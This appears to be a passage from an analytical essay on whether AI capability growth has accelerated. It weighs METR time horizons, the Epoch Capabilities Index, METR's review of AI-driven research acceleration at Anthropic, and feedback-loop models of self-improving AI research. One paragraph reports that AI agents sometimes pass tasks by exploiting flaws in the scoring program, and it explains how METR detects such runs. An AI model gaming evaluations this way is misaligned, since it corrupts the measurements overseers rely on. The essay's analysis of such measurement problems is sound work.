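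Fort and colleagues report that growth in a company's patents is still linked to growth in its sales per worker, at least as strongly as before, which they take as evidence that companies are not just patenting weaker ideas. They suggest that other influences on growth have weakened, perhaps including how much companies benefit from one another's ideas. They acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas and that their estimates do not establish cause and effect.

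Better research tools could explain the rise in patents per dollar, so these findings leave more room for feedback than falling research productivity suggests. They do not show that the gain is close to one, because the gain depends on how much the patented inventions help other researchers, and neither patent counts nor sales can measure that.

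## What public measures of AI progress show

Public measures of AI cover only a few years, but AI has improved so fast that a change in its growth rate can become visible within a year or two. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index have both risen about twice as fast since 2024 as before. The speedup could be a one-time increase to a higher, steady rate, or the start of a continuing acceleration.

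### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues built the first version of the measure in five steps:

1. They assembled 170 tasks that a program can score automatically. Of these, 66 take a person between one and 30 seconds, 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation.
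2. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
3. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.
4. They fitted the S-curve described earlier to each model's results and read off its time horizon, where the curve crosses 50%.
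5. They plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

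Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar for work that has to be reliable. His objection is a good reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do two days of work unsupervised, but it matters less for the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter but doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days at 50%.

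Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the small, unrepresentative group of people used to set the human completion times, and the artificial tasks. The tasks involve no other people or agents, and mistakes rarely have consequences. Kwa and colleagues had found that models do worse on messier tasks of the same length, although success rates on messier and less messy tasks improved at a similar pace.

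*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much errors in the human times matter. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One untested bias is that METR may have given its longest tasks to its best people. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than a typical worker would need, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

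### Three start dates, three doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of recent models with a larger set of 228 tasks. The next table shows how the doubling time depends on the first year included, with METR's 95% intervals where it gave them.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
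| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth is faster when measured from a later start date, which is consistent with acceleration. The comparison understates the change because the trend since 2019 includes the fast recent years.

Some of the difference comes from the tasks. The new task set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. For the same models released since 2024, it raised estimated growth from about tenfold to 17-fold a year. Growth since 2024 was faster than the long-run trend with both sets, but how much faster depends heavily on which tasks METR included.

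Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly harder for AI. This may also exaggerate the growth of 2024. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, had one of about 40 minutes. The best models therefore crossed this range at about the time growth seemed to speed up.

This explanation does not account for the growth since then, which was all above the easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours a year later, which is a doubling about every 97 days.

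### The correction of March 2026 and the edge of the test

When data are thin, a fitted S-curve can become far too steep, so METR's method includes a penalty on steepness. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in this penalty that had made the curves for the strongest models too flat. A flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so the mistake had lengthened these models' horizons by up to about a fifth. The correction reduced Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 to 293 minutes, which is an eighth of a doubling and hardly changes the trend.

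The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. METR can place a model's 50% point only if the model fails many of the longest tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The journalist Timothy B. Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about a year of progress at the recent pace. Lee concludes that the apparent speedup of early 2026 could be a statistical artifact. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, at about 16 hours, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

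Cheating adds more uncertainty. An AI agent sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR searches for such runs with keyword filters and AI models, and human reviewers then decide how to score them. These decisions can matter a lot when an agent's horizon is near the length of the longest tasks in the test. Suppose an agent solves 40% of 16-hour tasks honestly and cheats its way through another 20%. With an S-curve of typical steepness, its horizon is about 10 hours if cheating counts as failure and 26 hours if it counts as success. If all models cheated equally often, the choice would shift every horizon without changing the growth rate, but newer models may be better at finding flaws.

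In November 2026, METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon doubles about every 110 days (3.6 months), slower than the 89 days in the January table. The two figures come from different tasks, so the slowdown may not be real, but they provide no evidence that the doubling time has kept shrinking.

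### One exponential, a break or a smooth curve

Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But o3, released the next month, was significantly above the exponential, and they acknowledged that growth might have sped up in 2024.

A year later, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures: Epoch's own index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It judged each curve by how well it predicted the next six months when fitted only to earlier data.

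On the first three measures, two separate straight lines gave the best forecasts, one for ordinary language models and one for *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the test could not establish whether progress had shifted to a steeper line or accelerated smoothly. On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts.

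A forecaster in mid-2024 could not have known that reasoning models were coming or that they would need a separate trend line. The two-line model therefore benefits from hindsight, and the test does not correct for this. The evidence against a single exponential since 2023 is much stronger than the evidence for the two-line model.

The best-known accelerating curve comes from "AI 2027", a scenario that a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In its chart, each doubling of the time horizon takes about 15% less time than the one before. This is a hyperbola with r = 1.23 in the equation dA/dt = kA^r. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 4/0.15, or about 27 months. That date does not depend on the starting horizon, so an AI that could do one-second tasks at the start would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one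 that could do one-hour tasks. This is a good reason to distrust the curve far beyond the data.

Its forecast for 2025 was too high. In the discussion on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), one reader pointed out that the curve required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year, while GPT-5, released in August, had reached 25 minutes. No model came close to four hours by December.

This miss is evidence against the curve as drawn, but not against every accelerating curve. The next table compares METR's later 50% horizons with a steady exponential and with a curve in which each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before. Both curves start at Claude 3.7 Sonnet and end at GPT-6 Astra, whose horizon is taken as 40 hours.

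| Model | Horizon | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Months on the steady curve | Months on the accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 9.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 11.4 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |

The accelerating curve fits Opus 4.5 slightly better, and the steady curve fits Opus 4.6 clearly better. Doubling or halving any one model's horizon would move its date on these curves by two to five months, and an error that large is well within the uncertainty for the later models. A year and a half of horizons therefore cannot rule out either curve, even though the doubling time on the accelerating curve falls from almost five months to less than two and a half.

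Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that both "AI 2027" and extrapolations of METR's chart far overestimate what AI does in real work. OpenAI has published data on the tasks its staff give to AI, and the length of task that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either forecast implied. The data are useful because the tasks are real, but they cover only four months. Staff may also give harder work to better models, which would make the success rate rise more slowly than the models' ability.

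The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts earlier. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), its researchers now expect AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027, whereas one of them had previously expected this around 2030. The main reason for the change was METR's review of internal Anthropic data, not the public time horizons.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index depends less on any one set of tasks than the time horizon does. It behaves roughly like the logarithm of the time horizon, so acceleration would appear as an upward bend in the index itself.

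Using scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI found a breakpoint in April 2024. The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before then and 15 points a year afterwards, about 90% faster. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The next table gives the scores of four leading models.

| Model | Release | Score | Points a year since the previous row |
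|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 15.8 |

The apparent continuing acceleration in the last column depends on which models are in the table. The first interval mixes slow growth before the breakpoint with fast growth after it, and GPT-5 scored a little below the trend, which makes growth in the interval after it look fast. If the index had risen by exactly 14 points a year from o1 onwards, GPT-5 would have scored 152 and Astra 167.

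A smooth acceleration also fits these four scores. A curve whose growth rate rose evenly from 7 points a year in March 2023 to 16.5 in September 2026 would pass within a point of each. However, Epoch AI's estimates from the full data count against it. On the smooth curve, growth would average about 12 points a year between April 2024 and December 2025 and 14 between September 2024 and September 2026. Epoch AI estimates 15 and 14, so the rate did not rise as newer models came in. This favours one step followed by a steady rate, but only modestly, because a difference of a few points a year is small over such short periods.

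If the index keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will reach 195 in September 2028. If the rate keeps increasing as it does on the smooth curve, the index will reach about 205 by then, a difference of roughly eight months of progress at the steady rate. The two shapes also suggest different causes. A rising feedback gain would keep increasing the growth rate, whereas a new training method could raise it just once.

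A one-time jump in the level of ability can also look like faster growth. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year, jumps by 5 points when a new method arrives, and then goes back to rising by 10 points a year. Over any two years that include the jump, it gains 25 points, or 12.5 a year, even though the growth rate was the same before and after. Epoch AI's two-line model suggests both a jump and faster growth, since reasoning models started higher and then improved faster. The jump could also explain why the breakpoint falls in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released a preview of o1. The two segments of a broken line have to meet, so the line can fit a sudden jump only by bending before it.

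Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index by November 2026. Some observers see a second step around Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. Marcus cites a chart by Naam and considers Mythos close to the existing trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the public models are consistent with a step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but argues that this explanation fails once unreleased models are counted. METR's review of Anthropic included unreleased models. In that review, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

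Both could be true, because public scores lag behind what companies have built. If the delay between finishing a model and releasing it grows by three months over a year, that year's releases reflect only nine months of progress. The public trend would then be a quarter slower than the real one. Companies delayed several models in 2026 for safety reasons, so the public record may miss some recent acceleration.

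### Cyber tasks and algorithmic efficiency

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates time horizons for cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In late 2025, it estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By spring 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was under five months, and the newest models were above that trend.

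The shorter doubling-time estimates for cyber tasks are the clearest public sign of acceleration after 2024, but they don't directly measure a change in the growth rate. If a single exponential is refitted each time new models arrive, one recent jump will shorten the estimated doubling time with every new fit, just as continuing acceleration would. The results also depend on how much computation testers let a model use, and only a few cyber tasks are long enough to challenge the best models.

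*Algorithmic efficiency* is closer to the quantity that matters in a theory of feedback, because it measures how much research has improved AI apart from larger budgets. Researchers usually express it as the fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that this computation halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year. The 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to annual growth of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. Estimates based on the newer benchmark index are somewhat higher but similarly uncertain.

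The growth rate of efficiency could have doubled within this range and no one could tell. The estimate also ends before reasoning models appeared and covers only the first phase of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

Efficiency is also hard to separate from spending. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the gains came from a few changes that help large models much more than small ones, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A company that builds a larger model therefore gets a bigger efficiency gain from the same idea, so rising efficiency at the frontier can partly reflect faster spending. Nobody has yet published a data series good enough to test whether efficiency growth has accelerated.

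### What changed in 2024

The most likely cause of the step is *reinforcement learning* on problems with checkable answers. A model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI used this method to train o1, and other companies soon followed. Growth in training compute does not explain the step, because compute had been growing about fivefold a year since 2020 without a visible break.

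Models trained this way also write much longer chains of reasoning, so they use more computation for each answer. Epoch AI notes that these changes arrived within a few months of one another, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed. Marcus credits much of the recent progress to the software around the models, such as code interpreters and automatic checks. The source of the gains matters for feedback because a better training method lets a model do more with the same input, whereas a model that does better by using ten times as much computation on each task needs a larger input.

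The pattern across these tests supports the view that reinforcement learning is the main cause of the acceleration. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not trained models for such conditions. But its data include only about a year of models released before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

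There is also evidence that AI remains weak where answers are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of employees. These results show that ability on such tasks is low, but not that it is growing slowly, since a model could improve quickly and still fall short of a professional. No comparable results from earlier years show whether progress on these tasks has sped up.

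Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) helps check how large an effect reinforcement learning had. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that a huge increase in reinforcement learning could produce eight-hour horizons by August 2025. Progress was faster than in the past, perhaps by 50% according to estimates at the time, but there was no very large jump.

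If reinforcement learning caused growth to speed up, part of the speedup could be temporary. Suppose a company uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning and increases that share fivefold each year. The share reaches 5% after one year and 25% after two, and another fivefold increase would take it past 100%. Once the share stops growing, reinforcement learning can expand only as fast as the company's total computation. By autumn 2026, the fast trend had lasted about two years without a clear slowdown.

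Feedback from AI to AI research is a less likely explanation for a break this sharp. In the research model, the growth rate of technology can rise no faster than λn while the gain is below one. If λn is 50% a year, a 90% increase takes at least 15 months. The date of the break is uncertain enough that the rise could have taken that long, and research inputs may have been growing faster. But the models of early 2024 were of limited help to researchers, so a large effect from feedback at that time is hard to believe.

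### The first premise for AI

Public data support the claim that AI's growth rate has risen, at least for programming, mathematics and other work that a program can check. The growth rate roughly doubled in both METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index. Some of their tests overlap, but errors in the human completion times or in a single task set are unlikely to explain all of the increase. The data are too sparse to show whether growth has also sped up for work that depends on judgment.

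The evidence that the rate is still rising is much weaker. Public horizons and index scores since 2024 look more like steady growth after a single increase in the rate than like continuing acceleration. Only the cyber results clearly suggest that growth is still accelerating. The series are too short to rule out a moderate acceleration in 2026, especially one that began in unreleased models.

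## How strongly AI speeds up its own development

AI companies keep their newest models and research records private, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic let a small team from METR spend eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026 to investigate this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably the main cause. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

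The earlier period begins around the time Epoch AI's public index sped up, so if METR is right, the doubling at Anthropic came on top of the 2024 increase.

### What METR measured

According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team had benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, employee surveys, and about 15 interviews. Its main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The trend line for Anthropic's models' scores becomes about 1.9 times as steep in October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Three unreleased models extend the line, and The Indian Express reports that they finished training in July, August to September, and September to October.

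The result depends partly on how one analyses the scores. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, though 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that almost all of them came out near two. When METR included models from other companies, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or because its models are less tuned to the benchmarks than theirs. The first explanation would matter more here, because a company that is catching up can adopt methods others have already found, so its scores can rise quickly even if research at the frontier has not sped up.

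Toby Ord has a different objection, which 80,000 Hours considers the strongest. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, Ord finds that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were the only part of the analysis that Anthropic did not redact, but were not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

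### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because compute growth had not sped up. 80,000 Hours reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

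Some of the published evidence for AI's role comes from timing, since the break in the scores comes at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Researchers also told METR that AI had sped up their own areas considerably, and one described finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked. This is plausible evidence that AI helps, but it does little to show whether the right share is 80% or 40%. People were also still in charge of the research. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's caution that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

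The reasoning behind the 80% is mostly secret. METR writes that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that METR's team members disagreed with each other. The public can check the general shape of the published scores, but not the attribution to AI or METR's finding that no bottleneck was in sight.

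Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded on the day of publication in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

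METR lists reasons its estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high if Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, or if progress has been faster on tasks with checkable answers than on other work. It could be too low if some growth rates have risen again very recently, or if the index misses part of what the models can do. As an example of the last problem, 80,000 Hours points out that growth in mathematics test scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

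### Anthropic's own line

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from the automation of research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

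Anthropic's estimates moved towards this line over the autumn. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version was less definite, calling a factor above two plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling. According to Mowshowitz, that card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7.

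METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's threshold. Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon reach the threshold, and a later filing said that it had crossed it, as 80,000 Hours reports. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not scientifically important when the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

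Anthropic's line also differs from the threshold at which a feedback loop would run away without outside effort. In the research model, a gain of 0.5 is enough to double the steady growth rate, so a company can pass a factor of two and still be far from that threshold.

### Share of work, speed of tasks and speed of progress

AI companies publish several other figures about research automation that often sound more dramatic than a doubling. Some measure the share of the work that AI does, and others measure how fast people finish particular tasks, but neither kind measures how fast AI improves.

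Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's research work that Claude leads. That share rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August, still under human supervision. If AI did a quarter of the work without taking any human time, and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go at most a third faster. The true effect could be larger because AI also helps with the other three-quarters, or smaller if supervision takes time or AI mostly does work that people would have skipped.

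Code output measures speed on one kind of task. Anthropic's essay *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to the essay, this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

An eightfold increase in coding also has to pass through several other steps before it affects overall progress. One of them is experiments, which researchers need computing power to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which

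software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

The table applies this formula to the eightfold increase. The assumptions are that coding took half of researchers' time, that computing power for experiments stayed on its earlier trend, and that half of earlier progress came from better software and half from growing training compute.

| Quantity | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 8 times |
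| All research work | 1.8 times |
| Software progress | 1.4 times |
| Overall AI progress | 1.2 times |

The first step loses the most. Even if coding took no time at all, research work would only double in speed.

Controlled trials measure task speed better than counts of code do. In METR's first trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues published in 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%.

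The tools have improved a great deal since then. In newer data from METR's February progress report (METR, 2026), developers who had also taken part in the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval included no effect. The trial probably understated the benefit, because many developers did not want to work without AI and held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. This problem will get worse as AI improves, because the people who gain the most from it are the least willing to join a control group.

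Developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5, which is a good reason to doubt self-reports. In informal polls at Anthropic, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Correcting for the same proportional error as in the trial would reduce 12 to 8, but the error could easily be larger when people imagine doing a whole job without tools they now use all day.

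The OpenAI data that Naam cites measure what AI can complete, not how much faster OpenAI's researchers work. Companies could measure that speedup better. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) proposes that they track how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of people. If researchers spent less and less time coding but just as much time waiting for experiments, that would suggest experiments were the bottleneck.

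### From a doubled pace to faster researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in its assessment, runs the calculation in the other direction, from an assumed doubling of overall progress to how much faster the researchers must be working.

1. Overall ability depends on training compute and on software. Since growth in training compute did not speed up, software must provide all of the extra progress. If software provided half of the earlier progress, it must now advance three times as fast. If it provided two-thirds, it must advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.
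2. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up in software, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to keep the new pace. Cotra guesses that the help must by now be worth about 10 times the human labour.

Cotra finds that this agrees surprisingly well with the 12 times that staff reported. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second step is very sensitive to the exponent that represents the importance of labour. For software to advance three times as fast, labour must increase almost fortyfold if the exponent is 0.3, ninefold if it is 0.5, and about fivefold if it is 0.7. Nobody knows the exponent well enough to choose between these values.

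Tadepalli disputes the assumption that computing power for experiments stayed on its earlier trend. If AI makes researchers much faster, a company has a strong incentive to buy more of it. METR excludes training compute, but that does not settle the issue, because a company can use more chips for experiments without enlarging the runs that produce its models. In the formula above, tripling software progress requires 7.4 times as much labour if research computing is unchanged, but only three times as much if research computing also triples.

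Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. In a simplified calculation, if labour and research computing grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the software speed-up, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

The extra computing power is an indirect effect of AI, and so part of the feedback loop, if Anthropic bought it because better AI had made each experiment more valuable. It is an outside input if investors would have paid for it anyway. Tadepalli's argument therefore lowers the estimate of AI's direct effect but doesn't show that the whole loop is weaker.

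### Whether the loop could sustain itself

These estimates all concern how much AI helps now. Whether the loop could sustain itself depends on how fast research hits diminishing returns. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI did all the research while the number of chips stayed fixed. Their key number is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In the research model, this is λ/β, the gain the loop would have under full automation.

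One estimate of the gain under full automation comes from comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort. The efficiency of training language models doubled about 1.5 times a year up to 2023. If research effort doubled every year, the gain would be 1.5. If effort tripled every year, the gain would be 0.95. Uncertainty in the efficiency estimate matters just as much, since its 95% interval gives a gain anywhere from 0.9 to 2.4 if effort doubled every year.

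Eth and Davidson concluded that the loop could plausibly overcome diminishing returns. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for this number, with a central value of 1.2. This makes it about as likely as not that a fully automated loop would sustain itself. The estimates may be too high, because Gundlach found that much of the measured efficiency gain appears only in larger models, which suggests that a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would see less of it.

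Software is not the only feedback loop, since better AI can also help design chips, and better chips help AI research. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model research as a network of fields in which progress in one can raise the productivity of others. Two fields can then sustain each other even if neither could sustain itself. Suppose that software has a gain of 0.6 by itself and chip design has 0.4, and that a 1% improvement in either one eventually adds 0.5% to the other directly. The combined feedback sustains itself when the product of the two cross-effects exceeds the product of the amounts by which the two gains fall short of one. Here the cross-effects give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the shortfalls give 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the combined system is just above the threshold. Its growth would still be slow to start, because each cycle through hardware takes years.

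In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that the loops were not yet self-sustaining but were getting stronger. They and the two groups above wrote before METR published its assessment, so none of them could take the reported doubling into account.

### Computing power, training time and unautomated work

The most serious obstacle to a runaway in software alone is the computing power needed for experiments. Greenblatt's formula treats labour and computing power as partly interchangeable, so ten times as much labour with the same chips still makes software progress 3.5 times as fast. But if every idea needs a test of a fixed size, extra labour soon stops helping. Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power. It could do so fairly easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another, which allowed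 for the need to test ideas at the scale of the largest models.

Eth and Davidson reply that researchers can run smaller experiments and design them better, and that more efficient software lets the same chips run more tests. The last point is right for tests of a fixed difficulty, but efficiency helps less if ideas have to work on the largest models to be useful. METR looked for limits in compute for experiments and training, data, and algorithms, and found no significant evidence that any of them would stop progress within twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

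Training time also limits the loop, because the generation time can't be shorter than the time needed to train a model. Anthropic finished training three successive internal models between July and October 2026, so it can now finish new models within weeks of one another. But a company can train several models at once, so the time between finished models may be much shorter than the time one model takes to help design, train and test a better one.

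Work that AI cannot do also limits the gain. AI at Anthropic helps people far more than it replaces them, and judging which results to trust may be much harder to automate than coding. METR saw early signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more, which would partly remove this limit. The share of research that Claude leads is therefore worth tracking, though it is a poor measure of the current speed of research.

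Naam argues that the loop is several times too weak to sustain itself. Taken literally, that means a gain of perhaps 0.2 to 0.5. This is a strong objection to forecasts of an imminent runaway, but not to a subcritical explosion.

### What gain a doubling implies

The simplest way to estimate the gain, k, from METR's figures is to work out what fraction of today's software progress would disappear without AI's help. In the research model, feedback multiplies steady growth by 1/(1−k), so it supplies a fraction k of the resulting growth.

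Suppose that progress used to run at a pace of 1, half from software and half from training compute, and now runs at 2. If training compute still provides 0.5, software provides 1.5. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace, it provides 0.8 of the 1.5 units from software, so the gain is 0.8 / 1.5, or about 0.53. The next table shows the gain under different assumptions.

| Speed-up of overall progress | AI's share of the speed-up | Software's share of earlier progress | Implied gain |
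|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 80% | one-half | 0.53 |
| 1.3 times | 80% | one-half | 0.30 |
| 1.4 times | 80% | one-half | 0.36 |
| 3 times | 80% | one-half | 0.64 |
| 2 times | 44% | one-half | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 80% | one-third | 0.60 |
| 2 times | 80% | two-thirds | 0.48 |

Every row is below one, but this is not evidence for the third premise. A fraction of progress cannot exceed one, so the method would give an answer below the threshold even for a runaway loop. The method also assumes that growth has settled at its new rate, but the speed-up at Anthropic is only about a year old. If AI had made researchers ten times faster in a single step and then stopped improving their work, the true gain would be zero, and progress would speed up for a while before falling back towards its old rate as ideas became harder to find.

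A better method uses the growth rate of AI's help. The gain is the extra progress that follows from one more unit of progress, so it depends on how much more each new model helps than the last. Staff reported that AI's help doubled within a few months, from about 6 times to 12 times. If that took four months, help was growing at a rate of three doublings a year.

Suppose research inputs used to double once a year and produced the old rate of software progress. With the exponent of 0.55, labour alone would have to double 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times a year to match that rate. Three doublings of labour a year would therefore sustain 1.65 times the old rate. Software is now advancing at three times the old rate, so feedback can sustain 1.65/3, or 55%, of the progress that produces it, which is a gain of 0.55.

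| Change to the assumptions | Implied gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| AI's help doubled in two months instead of four | 1.10 |
| Research inputs used to double every 18 months instead of every year | 0.83 |
| AI's help really grew half as fast as staff reported | 0.28 |

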